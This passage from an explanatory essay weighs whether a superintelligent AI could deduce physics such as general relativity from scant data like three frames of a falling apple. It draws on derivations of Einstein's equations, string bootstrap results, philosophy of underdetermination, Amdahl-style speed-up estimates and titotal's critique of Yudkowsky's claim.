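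The derivation therefore holds only under certain conditions. *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016) quotes a version that requires forces to act locally, relativity to hold, and the full theory to have as many symmetries and derivatives as the free one. The result also applies only at low energies, because theorists can add terms that matter only where gravity is extremely strong, which is where they need a theory of quantum gravity. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) accepts that the argument yields Einstein's dynamics but finds that it doesn't fully explain why the gravitational field also determines which events can influence which.

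The mathematics is sound under those conditions. Padmanabhan's complaint still matters because checking a derivation of a known theory is easier than finding the theory, so the derivations don't show how hard it would have been to discover general relativity this way.

### Recovering string theory from a few assumptions

Some theorists now apply the same strategy to quantum gravity. In the bootstrap programme, they list conditions that any scattering amplitude should meet and look for the formulas that satisfy them all. String theory began this way (*Snowmass White Paper*, 2022). In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found an amplitude that met such conditions for particles that interact through the strong force. Physicists realised only later that it describes vibrating strings.

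Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024), in *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, asked which assumptions lead only to Veneziano's formula. They derived the particle masses rather than assuming them.

Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, reduced the assumptions further. When two particles collide at an energy that matches the mass of some heavier particle, the amplitude has a spike. The height of the spike depends on how much momentum passes between the colliding particles. The team proved that at sufficiently high energies the height must fall to zero at certain values of this momentum. They then made two assumptions:

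- At high energies, the amplitude falls off faster than any power of the energy.
- The spikes have no zeros except the ones that consistency requires.

Two formulas remain: Veneziano's, and the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, which describes closed strings and includes gravity.

These assumptions are stronger than "almost nothing" suggests. The paper acknowledges that extra zeros would be consistent and that forbidding them is its least conservative step. Quantum field theories such as the Standard Model don't have the rapid fall-off, so that assumption excludes them from the start. The calculation covers only the simplest exchanges between particles and leaves out further quantum corrections. According to the paper, experiment will probably not help in the foreseeable future, "or perhaps ever".

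In *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) drop the rule about zeros but assume maximal supersymmetry. Supersymmetry would pair each particle with a partner whose spin differs by one half, and the maximal kind has as many such pairings as possible. Under some further conditions, they prove that Veneziano's formula is the only one for a Yang–Mills theory of this kind. For gravity, they must also assume that the lightest massive level contains only finitely many spins, because otherwise a formula with infinitely many spins at a single mass also meets the conditions. The particles found in experiments don't form maximally supersymmetric families, so the proof applies to a world with more symmetry than the observed one.

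### What experiment supplied

None of these arguments starts from pure thought. The derivation of general relativity, the best of them, depends on at least six things that people learned by observing:

| Premise | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Special relativity | Experiments on electricity, magnetism and light |
| Quantum mechanics, which says what kinds of particle are possible | The colours of light from atoms and hot objects |
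| Gravity acts on matter | Everyday experience; Weinberg notes that a universe where gravitons couple to nothing is conceivable |
| The graviton has no mass | Gravity's unlimited range; a finite range gives wrong predictions even for weak gravity, according to Deser |
| Gravity has no noticeable spin-0 part | Observations of gravity, including the bending of starlight |
| The equations involve nothing beyond second derivatives | Observation, at least to a good approximation |

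When critics objected that he had simply assumed the last of these, Deser answered that this was "as true here as it was for Einstein and Newton". The list of premises is short, which supports the view that old data contain more than people have extracted. Physicists had all of them by the late 1920s, and none of them is a precise measurement. But each premise had rivals that were just as consistent, such as Newton's mechanics or a world without quantum mechanics.

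Consistency does much less to determine which particles exist. Deser used three spin-1 fields as an example, but the strong force has eight, and the Yang–Mills equations work equally well for many other numbers. Weinberg declined to explain why massless particles of spin 1 and 2 exist.

Consistency does restrict matter. The electric charges in each family of particles must add up to zero, or the quantum version of the theory would break down. Up and down quarks have charges of +2/3 and −1/3, and each comes in three varieties, so together they contribute +1. The electron contributes −1 and the neutrino 0. Nature has three such families, but a theory with only one would also meet this requirement.

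Calisto, Cheung and colleagues (2026) show how far such reasoning can reach in *The Equivalence Principle at High Energies Completes the Spectrum*. They assume that gravity treats all charges alike at high energies and that its interactions stay weak there. Given an exact symmetry and a single particle that carries its charge, they prove that particles must exist with every type of charge that can be built from that particle's charge. The symmetry and the first particle still have to be supplied as inputs.

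The free parameters are even harder to derive from consistency. Weinberg's argument shows that all particles share one gravitational coupling, but its size, Newton's constant, has to be measured in a laboratory. Deser's derivation also works with a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, but doesn't predict its value. Consistency hasn't fixed the 26 numbers of the Standard Model either. String theory has no such numbers to adjust, but it appears to allow an enormous "landscape" of possible universes with different particles and forces.

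### Eddington's attempt to calculate the constants

Arthur Eddington, an astronomer who had helped measure the bending of starlight in 1919, believed physicists could derive the constants by reasoning alone. In a 1936 book he imagined an intelligence that knew how human minds organise experience but nothing about our universe. He thought this intelligence could work out all the physics that people had learned by experiment, though not particular facts such as the size of the Earth.

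The constant Eddington most famously tried to derive was the fine-structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It is a pure number, the same in any system of units, so it seemed that mathematics alone might determine it. Its inverse, 1/α, is close to 137. In 1929 Eddington argued that 1/α had to be exactly 136, because a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns has 16 × 17 ÷ 2 = 136 independent entries. Measurements favoured 137, and he soon revised his argument to add one, which led to a joke of the time that called him Sir Arthur Adding-One. He later calculated that the universe contains exactly 136 × 2²⁵⁶ protons.

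The measured value of 1/α is now 137.036. Experimenters know it to better than one part in a billion, so 137 is wrong by more than 100,000 times the uncertainty. Physicists have also learned that α changes with energy. At the energies where colliders produce Z bosons, 1/α is about 128, which makes it hard to see why the low-energy value should be a whole number.

Eddington's reasoning produced 136 and then, after he looked at the data, 137. Because his argument could yield either number, its agreement with one of them is almost no evidence for it. The spin-2 argument can't be adjusted to fit the data in this way. If lead and wood fell at different rates in a vacuum, physicists would have to give up one of its premises.

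## The view that experiment cannot be replaced

Even the best arguments from consistency needed premises that came from observation. Many physicists and philosophers think they always will, because only an experiment can show which of several consistent theories describes the world. A better theorist would also think of more consistent theories, leaving experimenters with more to rule out.

### Why data can leave several theories standing

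Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, argued that nobody tests a hypothesis on its own. To make a prediction, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated its position, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. Nobody found it, because the error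 was in Newton's theory. Le Verrier used the same reasoning in both cases, and it took observation to show that he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

Duhem also denied that refuting one theory proves its rival. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted and the particle theory did not. Duhem granted that light might be a swarm of particles or a wave, then asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" His doubt was reasonable, since physicists now think light consists of photons, which resemble waves in some experiments and particles in others.

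The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, even if that means dismissing an observation as a hallucination. In practice people prefer simple theories and small changes, and Quine called these preferences pragmatic. In Bayesian terms they are part of the prior, which Solomonoff induction bases on program length.

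Quine's critics think he proved less than he seemed to. Larry Laudan objected that saving a theory from contrary evidence can be logically possible without being reasonable. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that the claim that evidence can never settle on one theory relies on an inadequate account of how evidence supports theories. Philip Kitcher asked people who say there might always be a rival theory to produce one.

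These replies succeed against the claim that every theory always has an equally good rival, but the case for experiment depends only on the weaker claim that the evidence available today often fits several serious theories. Kyle Stanford defends a version of this weaker claim with historical examples. The evidence available before Newton's mechanics replaced Descartes's supported both theories equally well, but nobody had thought of Newton's yet. The same was true before modern mechanics replaced Newton's. He expects that today's theories also have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

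His examples partly support Yudkowsky. If the evidence for the right hypothesis was already available but no one had thought of it, a better thinker could have found it earlier. But if the evidence supported two theories equally, that thinker would still have needed new evidence to choose between them.

Better instruments can often supply the evidence needed to choose between two theories. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that theories may agree about everything observable today but disagree about something that a future instrument can detect. For example, an accurate enough clock can distinguish Einstein's gravity from Newton's where cruder instruments can't. In a few cases, neither experiment nor thought could settle the question. According to John Earman, general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart.

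The free parameters of the Standard Model are a simpler example of the limits of thought, because the theory does not predict their values and they have to be measured. An AI can look up the measured values, but the same limit applies to numbers that nobody has measured, such as the mass of whatever particle dark matter might consist of.

### Experiments that ran ahead of theory

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought his colleagues paid too much attention to theories and too little to laboratories. His *Representing and Intervening* (1983) collects cases in which "the observations preceded any formulation of theory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, 1998). In the seventeenth century, Rasmus Bartholin noticed that a crystal called Iceland spar produces a double image, Francesco Grimaldi and Robert Hooke saw light spread around edges, and Isaac Newton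 split sunlight into colours. William Herschel later studied radiant heat, now called infrared radiation, without any theory of what it was.

The encyclopedia also cites nineteenth-century measurements of the light that atoms give off, which experimenters made without guidance from theory. Quantum mechanics, one of the premises of the graviton argument, later explained those measurements.

The same cases can support the view that data are plentiful. Augustin Fresnel properly explained the double image, as an effect of light waves that vibrate sideways, about 150 years after Bartholin's report. A better theorist might have saved most of that time, but it is hard to see how anyone who had never handled such a crystal would have known there was something to explain.

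Hacking thought that either theory or experiment can come first. Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein predicted in 1924 and 1925 that a gas of certain atoms would suddenly collect in its lowest energy state if it were cold enough. Experimenters took 70 years to produce such a gas. Experiment came first for the electron's spin. Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach published an experiment in 1922 that physicists now count as evidence of spin, three years before anyone proposed the idea.

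Hacking also stressed that experimenters change what they study. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell and sees it change as expected has more reason to trust the microscope than one who only looks. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025), Karthik Duraisamy, a computational scientist at the University of Michigan, applies a similar point to AI. He argues that passively recorded data show which things occur together, but scientists also need to know what happens when somebody changes one of them. His example is Michael Faraday, who discovered by experiment that magnetism can produce an electric current, decades before James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations from which it follows. The current appears only while the magnetism through the wire is changing, so a camera pointed at a magnet lying still beside a coil would never have recorded it.

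Duraisamy also argues that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This argument is much weaker than the Faraday example. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that the laws of physics are among the unprovable truths, and an AI could miss many truths and still find those laws.

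Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a good enough reasoner might find answers in old observations, but this can work only if somebody kept them. CERN's Large Hadron Collider produces far more collisions than its computers can store, so automatic filters quickly select which ones to record. An AI that later thought of a new particle could not search the discarded collisions for it. In the 1970s, one team set its detector to record only events that contained a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. This setting would have missed neutral currents, a new kind of weak-force interaction, because they produce no muon. The team changed the filter after theorists convinced them that neutral currents were important.

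### Hossenfelder on beauty

That team needed theorists to tell it where to look. The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks physicists now depend on such advice far more than they used to. In her book *Lost in Math* (2018), she writes that physicists haven't improved the foundations of their subject for more than thirty years, and she blames their taste for beautiful mathematics.

Hossenfelder (2018), in *A Theory with No Strings Attached*, an excerpt from her book, accepts that physicists can't test every idea and must choose some before they have evidence. She thinks they choose on social and aesthetic grounds. Choosing this way did less harm in the past, because theorists had to give up bad ideals of beauty as new data arrived. Today an experiment on the foundations of physics can take decades and cost billions of dollars, and theorists have to say where to look. If their taste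 is wrong, the experiment may find nothing, and they may learn little about where to look next.

The Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek (2018) agrees that many physicists share her disappointment but rejects her diagnosis. In *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, he replies that symmetry is central to the Standard Model and helped physicists discover it. He thinks progress is slow largely because earlier theories were so successful that they are hard to improve. He also considers her account of the recent past too gloomy because it omits the discovery that neutrinos have mass, which unified theories of the forces had predicted.

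The success of symmetry is compatible with Hossenfelder's argument. Physicists built the Standard Model while accelerators were regularly producing surprises, so they could quickly drop beautiful ideas that failed. Einstein's semivectors were also beautiful, but he had no data to show him they were wrong. The physicist Chad Orzel writes that if physics is in crisis, it has too much theory and too little experiment.

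Hossenfelder's argument therefore counts against theorists who expect beauty to replace evidence, but it doesn't imply that better theorists would be useless. If experimenters can afford only one large machine in a generation, good advice about which one to build is very valuable. An AI without human tastes might give better advice, but it would still need a way to rank untested theories, and it couldn't check that ranking without data either.

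### Kelly and Amodei on what intelligence cannot speed up

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that more intelligence is enough to solve any problem. He was responding to people who expected a superintelligence to work out how proteins fold within hours, order some proteins by email and have working nanotechnology within days. Kelly writes that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

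Kelly argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist. Collecting them takes time that thinking can't shorten, since cells grow at their own pace. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He does expect AI to speed up science, and he thinks it would ask questions that no human would ask.

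The claim about colliders is too strong, because people can learn new things from old equations, as they did when Schwarzschild's solution turned out to describe black holes. Kelly was also partly wrong about proteins. AlphaFold, an AI from Google DeepMind, now predicts in seconds a protein structure that might once have taken a doctorate to determine. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had measured. In a November 2025 blog post, *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that those measurements took about 100,000 years of doctoral work.

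Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He doubts that they would transform the world within days, and he also doubts that they would add very little. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence adds to a given task, and which other things run short once intelligence is abundant. He lists five:

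- the speed of the outside world, since cells, machines and people take time to respond
- the need for data
- the complexity of some systems, such as chaotic ones that nobody can predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, including laws and habits
- the laws of physics

His example of missing data is particle physics, where he writes that today's researchers are very ingenious and have invented many theories, but "lack the data to choose between them" because accelerators supply so little. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

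Duraisamy, by contrast, writes that the bottleneck in high-energy physics has moved towards managing complexity, because experiments such as the LHC produce so much data. Both descriptions can be right, because physicists have enormous amounts of data from the energies the LHC reaches but none from colliders at higher energies, where many untested theories make their distinctive predictions. A better analyst would help with the existing data.

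Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time. An intelligent enough AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals, or help to build the instruments that collect the missing data. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still underestimates AI's ability to get around the limits, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. In biology, Amodei thinks enough talented researchers could make the most important discoveries, many of them new tools, at least ten times faster. So he disagrees with Kelly about how much a lack of ideas holds back science.

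### Putting numbers on the middle view

A formula from computing makes this disagreement more precise. In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that faster processors help only with the part of a job that they can speed up. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes on reasoning. If AI makes the reasoning s times faster, it takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

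1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the total speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of time spent reasoning (p) | Reasoning 10 times faster | Reasoning 100 times faster | Reasoning instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

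If reasoning takes half the time in research, even infinitely fast reasoning would only double the pace. Making reasoning 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster would raise the overall pace only from about 1.8 times the original to about 2 times.

Duraisamy applies this formula to several fields. He divides the obstacles to research into deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and checking and regulation. He assumes that AI mainly speeds up insight and routine labour, along with parts of the experiments and checking. For pure mathematics, he suggests that AI can remove about 90% of the bottleneck, which gives a maximum speedup of 10 times. For commercial aviation, he suggests 30%, which gives about 1.4 times, because manufacturers must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. He gives no figures for drugs,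 materials or fusion. He expects testing new drugs and materials to keep taking years, and says only that some of the same bottlenecks might apply to fusion.

These shares are Duraisamy's guesses, and the one for mathematics already looks low for some problems. OpenAI's agents took only days to settle the Navier–Stokes question, which had been open for decades. Duraisamy also says that his categories overlap and that he has assumed their proportions stay the same, though he acknowledges that AI might pass a threshold after which the proportions shift and progress becomes much faster.

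### A better thinker needs fewer experiments

The best reply to this calculation is that p, the fraction of the work that faster thought speeds up, is not fixed. Amdahl's formula assumes that a faster thinker runs the same experiments as a slow one, but a better thinker could skip many of them. Suppose a project takes ten rounds of research, each with a month of thought and a month in the laboratory. Instant thought cuts it from 20 months to 10, a speed-up of 2 times. If the thinker also needs only two of the ten experiments, the project takes two months, a speed-up of 10 times.

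In general, if better reasoning divides the time spent on experiments by k, the formula becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

With instant reasoning, the speed-up is k/(1 − p). Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree mainly about how large k can be. Yudkowsky thinks people waste most of their evidence, which would make k very large. Kelly thinks k would be small in biology and particle physics because most of the necessary experiments haven't been done yet.

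Information theory limits k for a given task. Suppose a material loses its electrical resistance below one of 1,024 equally likely temperatures, and each test shows whether a chosen temperature is too high. Working upwards one step at a time takes about 512 tests on average, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, so k is about 50. Even a superintelligence can't average fewer than ten of these yes-or-no tests unless it has a theory that makes some temperatures more likely than others. Competent experimenters already test the middle, so any further reduction in tests would have to come from such a theory.

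Particle physics is a hard case for this reply. If all the surviving theories predict the same results for every existing experiment, choosing between them takes at least one new experiment, however good the reasoning, and that experiment may need a new collider. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a collider project takes 30 years, three for design and analysis and 27 for building and running the machine. Instant reasoning would save three years, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. An AI that also halved the time for building and running would finish in 13.5 years. To do much better, it would have to find a quicker experiment for which the theories make different predictions, and nobody knows whether one exists.

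## What three frames of a falling apple can show

How many experiments a better thinker can skip depends on how much information its existing data contain. Yudkowsky's example is a webcam pointed at a falling apple, and school physics is enough to estimate how much information the video contains. The calculation below assumes 30 frames a second, and most of its assumptions favour the AI.

### Measuring gravity from three positions

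Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames, and Δt the time between frames, here 1/30 of a second. The apple moves x₂ − x₁ in the first interval and x₃ − x₂ in the second. It is speeding up, so the second distance is longer, and the difference between the two is

x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = g(Δt)²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². This comes to about 1.1 cm, which is easy to see.

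Suppose the AI can locate the apple in each frame to within 0.1 mm, which is a fifth of a pixel if the picture is 1,000 pixels high and covers half a metre. The middle position is doubled in the expression, so the error in the result is √(1² + 2² + 1²) = √6 times 0.1 mm, or about 0.24 mm. Three frames therefore give g to within about 2%.

Real measurements tend to be worse. In *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026) filmed ten falls of a ball from a height of 2 metres. At 30 frames a second, their values of g scattered by about 4%, even though each fall lasted about 19 frames.

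The 2% also holds only if the AI is given the size of something in the picture and the time between frames. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models estimate sizes and speeds from video, points out that a video alone gives motion only in pixels. The AI needs one real size, speed or acceleration to convert pixels into metres. From three frames alone, it could tell that the apple sped up, but the same frames could also show a boulder filmed from farther away at a slower frame rate.

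Three frames also can't show whether the acceleration was constant, because constant acceleration can be made to fit any three positions. A fourth frame would allow the first test, and would reveal a change in acceleration of more than about 4% from one interval to the next. The LessWrong summary of *That Alien Message* makes a milder claim than the story does, that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from one or two frames. Two frames show only a speed, but the claim would be reasonable for five or six.

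### Why the frames can't separate Newton from Einstein

According to Newton, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so the apple's acceleration should increase slightly as it falls. An apple dropped from rest falls about 2 cm in the time the three frames cover. Over a fall of height h, g increases by a fraction 2h/R, where R is the Earth's radius, which is about 7 parts in a billion here. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the increase would be 3h/R, or about 10 parts in a billion. With a 2% error, the frames can't show whether gravity varies with distance.

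Einstein's corrections to Newton are smaller still, with a relative size of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This estimate is of order GM/(Rc²), where G is Newton's constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The error in g would have to shrink by a factor of about 30 million to reach that size. Averaging N independent measurements divides the random error by √N, so this would take about 10¹⁵ measurements, or roughly three million years of continuous video.

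Averaging also doesn't reduce systematic errors, which shift every measurement in the same direction. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo also measured g with a pendulum. Their eight runs agreed with one another to about 0.4%, but the average was 1.2% too high whether they used 10 frames a second or 120. *Don't throw that video away!* (2023) reports 9.4 ± 0.1 m/s² from a video of a falling bear, which is below the true value by about four times the stated error.

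Air also causes a systematic error by partly holding the apple up. *Motion of falling object*, which describes drop-tower measurements, gives the density of dry air as 1.225 kg/m³. At that density, the air supports about 0.14% of a 100-gram apple's weight, an effect two million times larger than Einstein's correction. To detect that correction, the AI would have to allow for the air's support almost perfectly, using only pictures in which the air is invisible. It would also need an equally accurate scale in the picture, such as a 10 cm ruler with an error smaller than the width of an atom.

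Even a perfect value of g wouldn't favour Einstein over Newton. The difference of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ is between the accelerations the two theories predict for a planet of known mass and radius, and the video shows neither. An AI that assumed Newton's theory would record a very slightly different g. Once g is known, the theories differ far less in the motion they predict. Nagornyi, Zanimonskiy and Zanimonskiy (2012), in *Can corner-cube absolute gravimeters sense the effects of Special Relativity?*, estimate that detecting relativity in an object falling at 2 metres a second would require a sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁷.

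The best falling-body gravimeters drop a glass reflector in a vacuum and track it with a laser. *Relativistic Theory of the Falling Retroreflector Gravimeter* (Ashby, 2017) analyses 5,000 drops from one such instrument and reports that it measures g to about one part in a billion. At that precision, Ashby has to include the weakening of gravity with height and even the time that light spends inside the glass, but he leaves out the relativistic terms in the reflector's motion as negligible.

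A different instrument, the atomic clock, can detect relativity over a short distance. In 2010, physicists raised one by about 33 cm and saw it run faster, as general relativity predicts.

### titotal's objections

titotal, who has a doctorate and works in computational physics, attacked the claim in 2023 mainly by asking what else could explain the frames. The camera might be inside a spaceship that is accelerating at a constant rate. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might carry some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to it. Perhaps things just accelerate unless something stops them. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours all of these over Newton's law, which requires an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it.

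This exaggerates how much a large mass counts against a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction penalizes a hypothesis for the length of its description, and 10²⁵ takes only a few characters to write. Newton's law is at a disadvantage because its extra length doesn't improve the prediction. titotal makes this point in the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple*, arguing that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would leave out Newton and Einstein and put in a constant downward force. That rule is shorter than either theory and predicts the frames just as well.

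One commenter replied that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions. (Anything that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance.) titotal agreed that the guess was worth considering, but asked where the frames show gravity varying with distance.

titotal also argues that a video of two falling apples would count against Newton, because the apples should attract each other and visibly don't. The post's arithmetic contains a slip. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

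F = Gm²/r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and the post uses roughly the same number for the acceleration, without dividing by the apple's mass of 0.1 kg. The acceleration is really about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times the post's figure:

| Two apples at rest in empty space | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
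| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The conclusion still holds, because each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom in the time covered by three frames. But for the same reason, the lack of visible attraction is hardly evidence against Newton. His law doesn't predict the value of G, and G would have to be about six billion times larger before the pull between the apples moved them by more than the error in the frames, so the video rules out only a very strong attraction.

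According to titotal, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 1790s using balls of about 160 kg, a torsion balance (a hanging rod that turns under tiny forces) and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational pull of another apple. Filming more apples might not average out the wind, because two apples side by side could disturb the air in a way that draws them together. To measure the force, somebody has to isolate it from everything else, and titotal writes that such an experiment "cannot be conducted by accident".

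Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass has a similar problem. How far a blade bends depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so stronger gravity acting on stiffer grass would produce the same picture. titotal points out that the AI doesn't know the density of the grass or what holds it upright.

The post invites readers to deduce general relativity from its pictures, and only then reveals that they are computer graphics. An AI can't be sure that its own frames aren't simulated too, and nobody simulating one apple would bother to program general relativity. A reader on Substack added that a hand-made animation might follow no physics at all. These doubts give an AI reason to hesitate, but the measurement problem is more serious because it remains even if the AI is certain the video is real.

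### What else is in the picture

The calculation of g uses only the apple's position, which is a tiny part of the data. Knowing g to 2% means picking one value out of about fifty, which takes fewer than six bits. Three uncompressed one-megapixel frames contain 72 million bits in total. Many of those bits are redundant, and titotal notes that even a 400-megapixel camera records very little information with its lens cap on, but a picture of an apple in daylight contains much more.

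titotal accepts that two frames could be enough to discover three-dimensional space. If the apple turns slightly, marks near its centre shift more than marks near its edge, some marks vanish at one side, and new ones appear at the other. A solid object seen from one direction explains all this neatly. Commenters added that shadows show where the light comes from. An AI could thus learn a fair amount of geometry and optics before it had learned anything precise about gravity.

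One commenter thought that the apple's spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength, would help an AI work out that the apple contains water. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals for each point, through red, green and blue filters, which are too few to reconstruct the spectrum. titotal could imagine an AI with a spectrograph, which measures the wavelengths separately, guessing that light comes in discrete amounts. So a small file from the right instrument may be more useful than a lot of webcam footage.

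The same commenter pointed to astronomers, who detect planets around other stars from a slight dimming of the starlight. titotal answered that astronomers can do this because they already know physics from experiments on Earth. Both are right, and the example suggests that an AI's background knowledge matters more than the number of frames.

The most useful clue about gravity would be two unlike objects falling together. If an apple and a pebble accelerate equally to within a few percent, something like an electric force is a poor explanation, because the objects' charges would have to be proportional to their masses. A spaceship accelerating upwards would explain the equal fall, since its floor would rise towards both objects at the same rate. titotal lists the spaceship as a rival to gravity, but Einstein used this resemblance between gravity and acceleration, called the equivalence principle,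 as his starting point for general relativity.

So the video can contain a weak version of the clue that led to Einstein's theory. It is weak because a camera can't weigh anything, so the AI would have to guess that the pebble and the apple have different masses. Einstein could also combine the clue with special relativity, which a falling apple shows no sign of.

### A message that readers did decode

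In 2022 a LessWrong user tested the idea behind Yudkowsky's story on real people. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers a binary file, with no explanation of its format, and two weeks to work out what process had generated it, which they did in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers, beginning with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program that generated it reads two numbers, x and y, from the front of a queue and adds three new ones, xy + 1, x − y and y − x, to the end. If a number gets too large, the program halves it instead. One reader noticed that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones, found the other patterns by experimenting, and wrote a short program that reproduced the file bit for bit.

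In *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser counts this as a point in favour of intelligence, but considers the puzzle a little too easy. The puzzle used a standard computer format for numbers, and the file contained everything the system did, whereas a video of an apple contains only a few measurements of something much larger. The solvers could also confirm their answer, because only a correct rule was likely to reproduce every bit. An AI whose measurements are 2% off can't confirm a law of gravity that way, because many different laws would fit.

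### Inventing a theory and having reason to believe it

Yudkowsky wrote in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence would "invent" general relativity as a hypothesis. titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations of gravity without having deduced them. Unlike the monkey, a superintelligence would understand what it had written and could see that the theory fits the frames. But that fit is a reason to believe the theory only if rival theories fit the frames worse.

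Newton's theory fits almost exactly as well. Even if the AI somehow knew the Earth's mass and radius, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ would differ by only about 8 × 10⁻¹² metres, against an error of 0.24 mm. For ordinary random errors, the average evidence in favour of the true theory is

(difference ÷ error)² ÷ (2 ln 2) bits

which is less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits here, compared with the 27 or so needed in Yudkowsky's example of a hundred million theories. General relativity could well be on the AI's list after three frames, as he claims, but its position there would depend almost entirely on the prior.

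Having the theory on the list is still useful. An AI that had thought of both Newton's and Einstein's theories could work out where their predictions differ, and would know to ask for a better clock instead of more observations of falling apples. Inventing theories can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, but the AI would still need somebody to provide the clock.

A real AI would start with far more than three frames, and titotal doubts that the limits of an AI restricted to them will reassure anyone. An AI that has read the physics literature already has Cavendish's result, centuries of observations of Mercury, and Einstein's equations. It would recognise the apple, know roughly how big apples are, and recall g more precisely than it could measure it from the video.

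AI models in late 2025 already relied heavily on this kind of knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the models only the written question, without the video, the best model still scored 39%, down from 56%. They also gave the models false sizes and speeds, up to 1,000 times too small or 700 times too large. The models' answers should have changed in proportion, but they stayed close to everyday values, and the best model's score dropped to 15%.

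Video-generating models had learned even less about falling, although they train on far more footage than three frames. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) tested them with two identical balls dropped from different heights at the same moment. In most models, the balls took different times to fall the same distance.

Those systems are a year old, and their failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could extract from a video. They show that an AI can learn a lot of physics without inferring it from what it sees. That hardly matters for known physics, but the apple's problem of too little data returns with questions that no existing measurement can answer, such as how gravity acts between single particles.

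## What Einstein knew when he found general relativity

No new measurement prompted Einstein to replace Newton's theory of gravity. When he took up the problem in 1907, Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets almost perfectly, with Mercury the main exception. General relativity is therefore the best historical case of mathematics achieving what usually requires new data.

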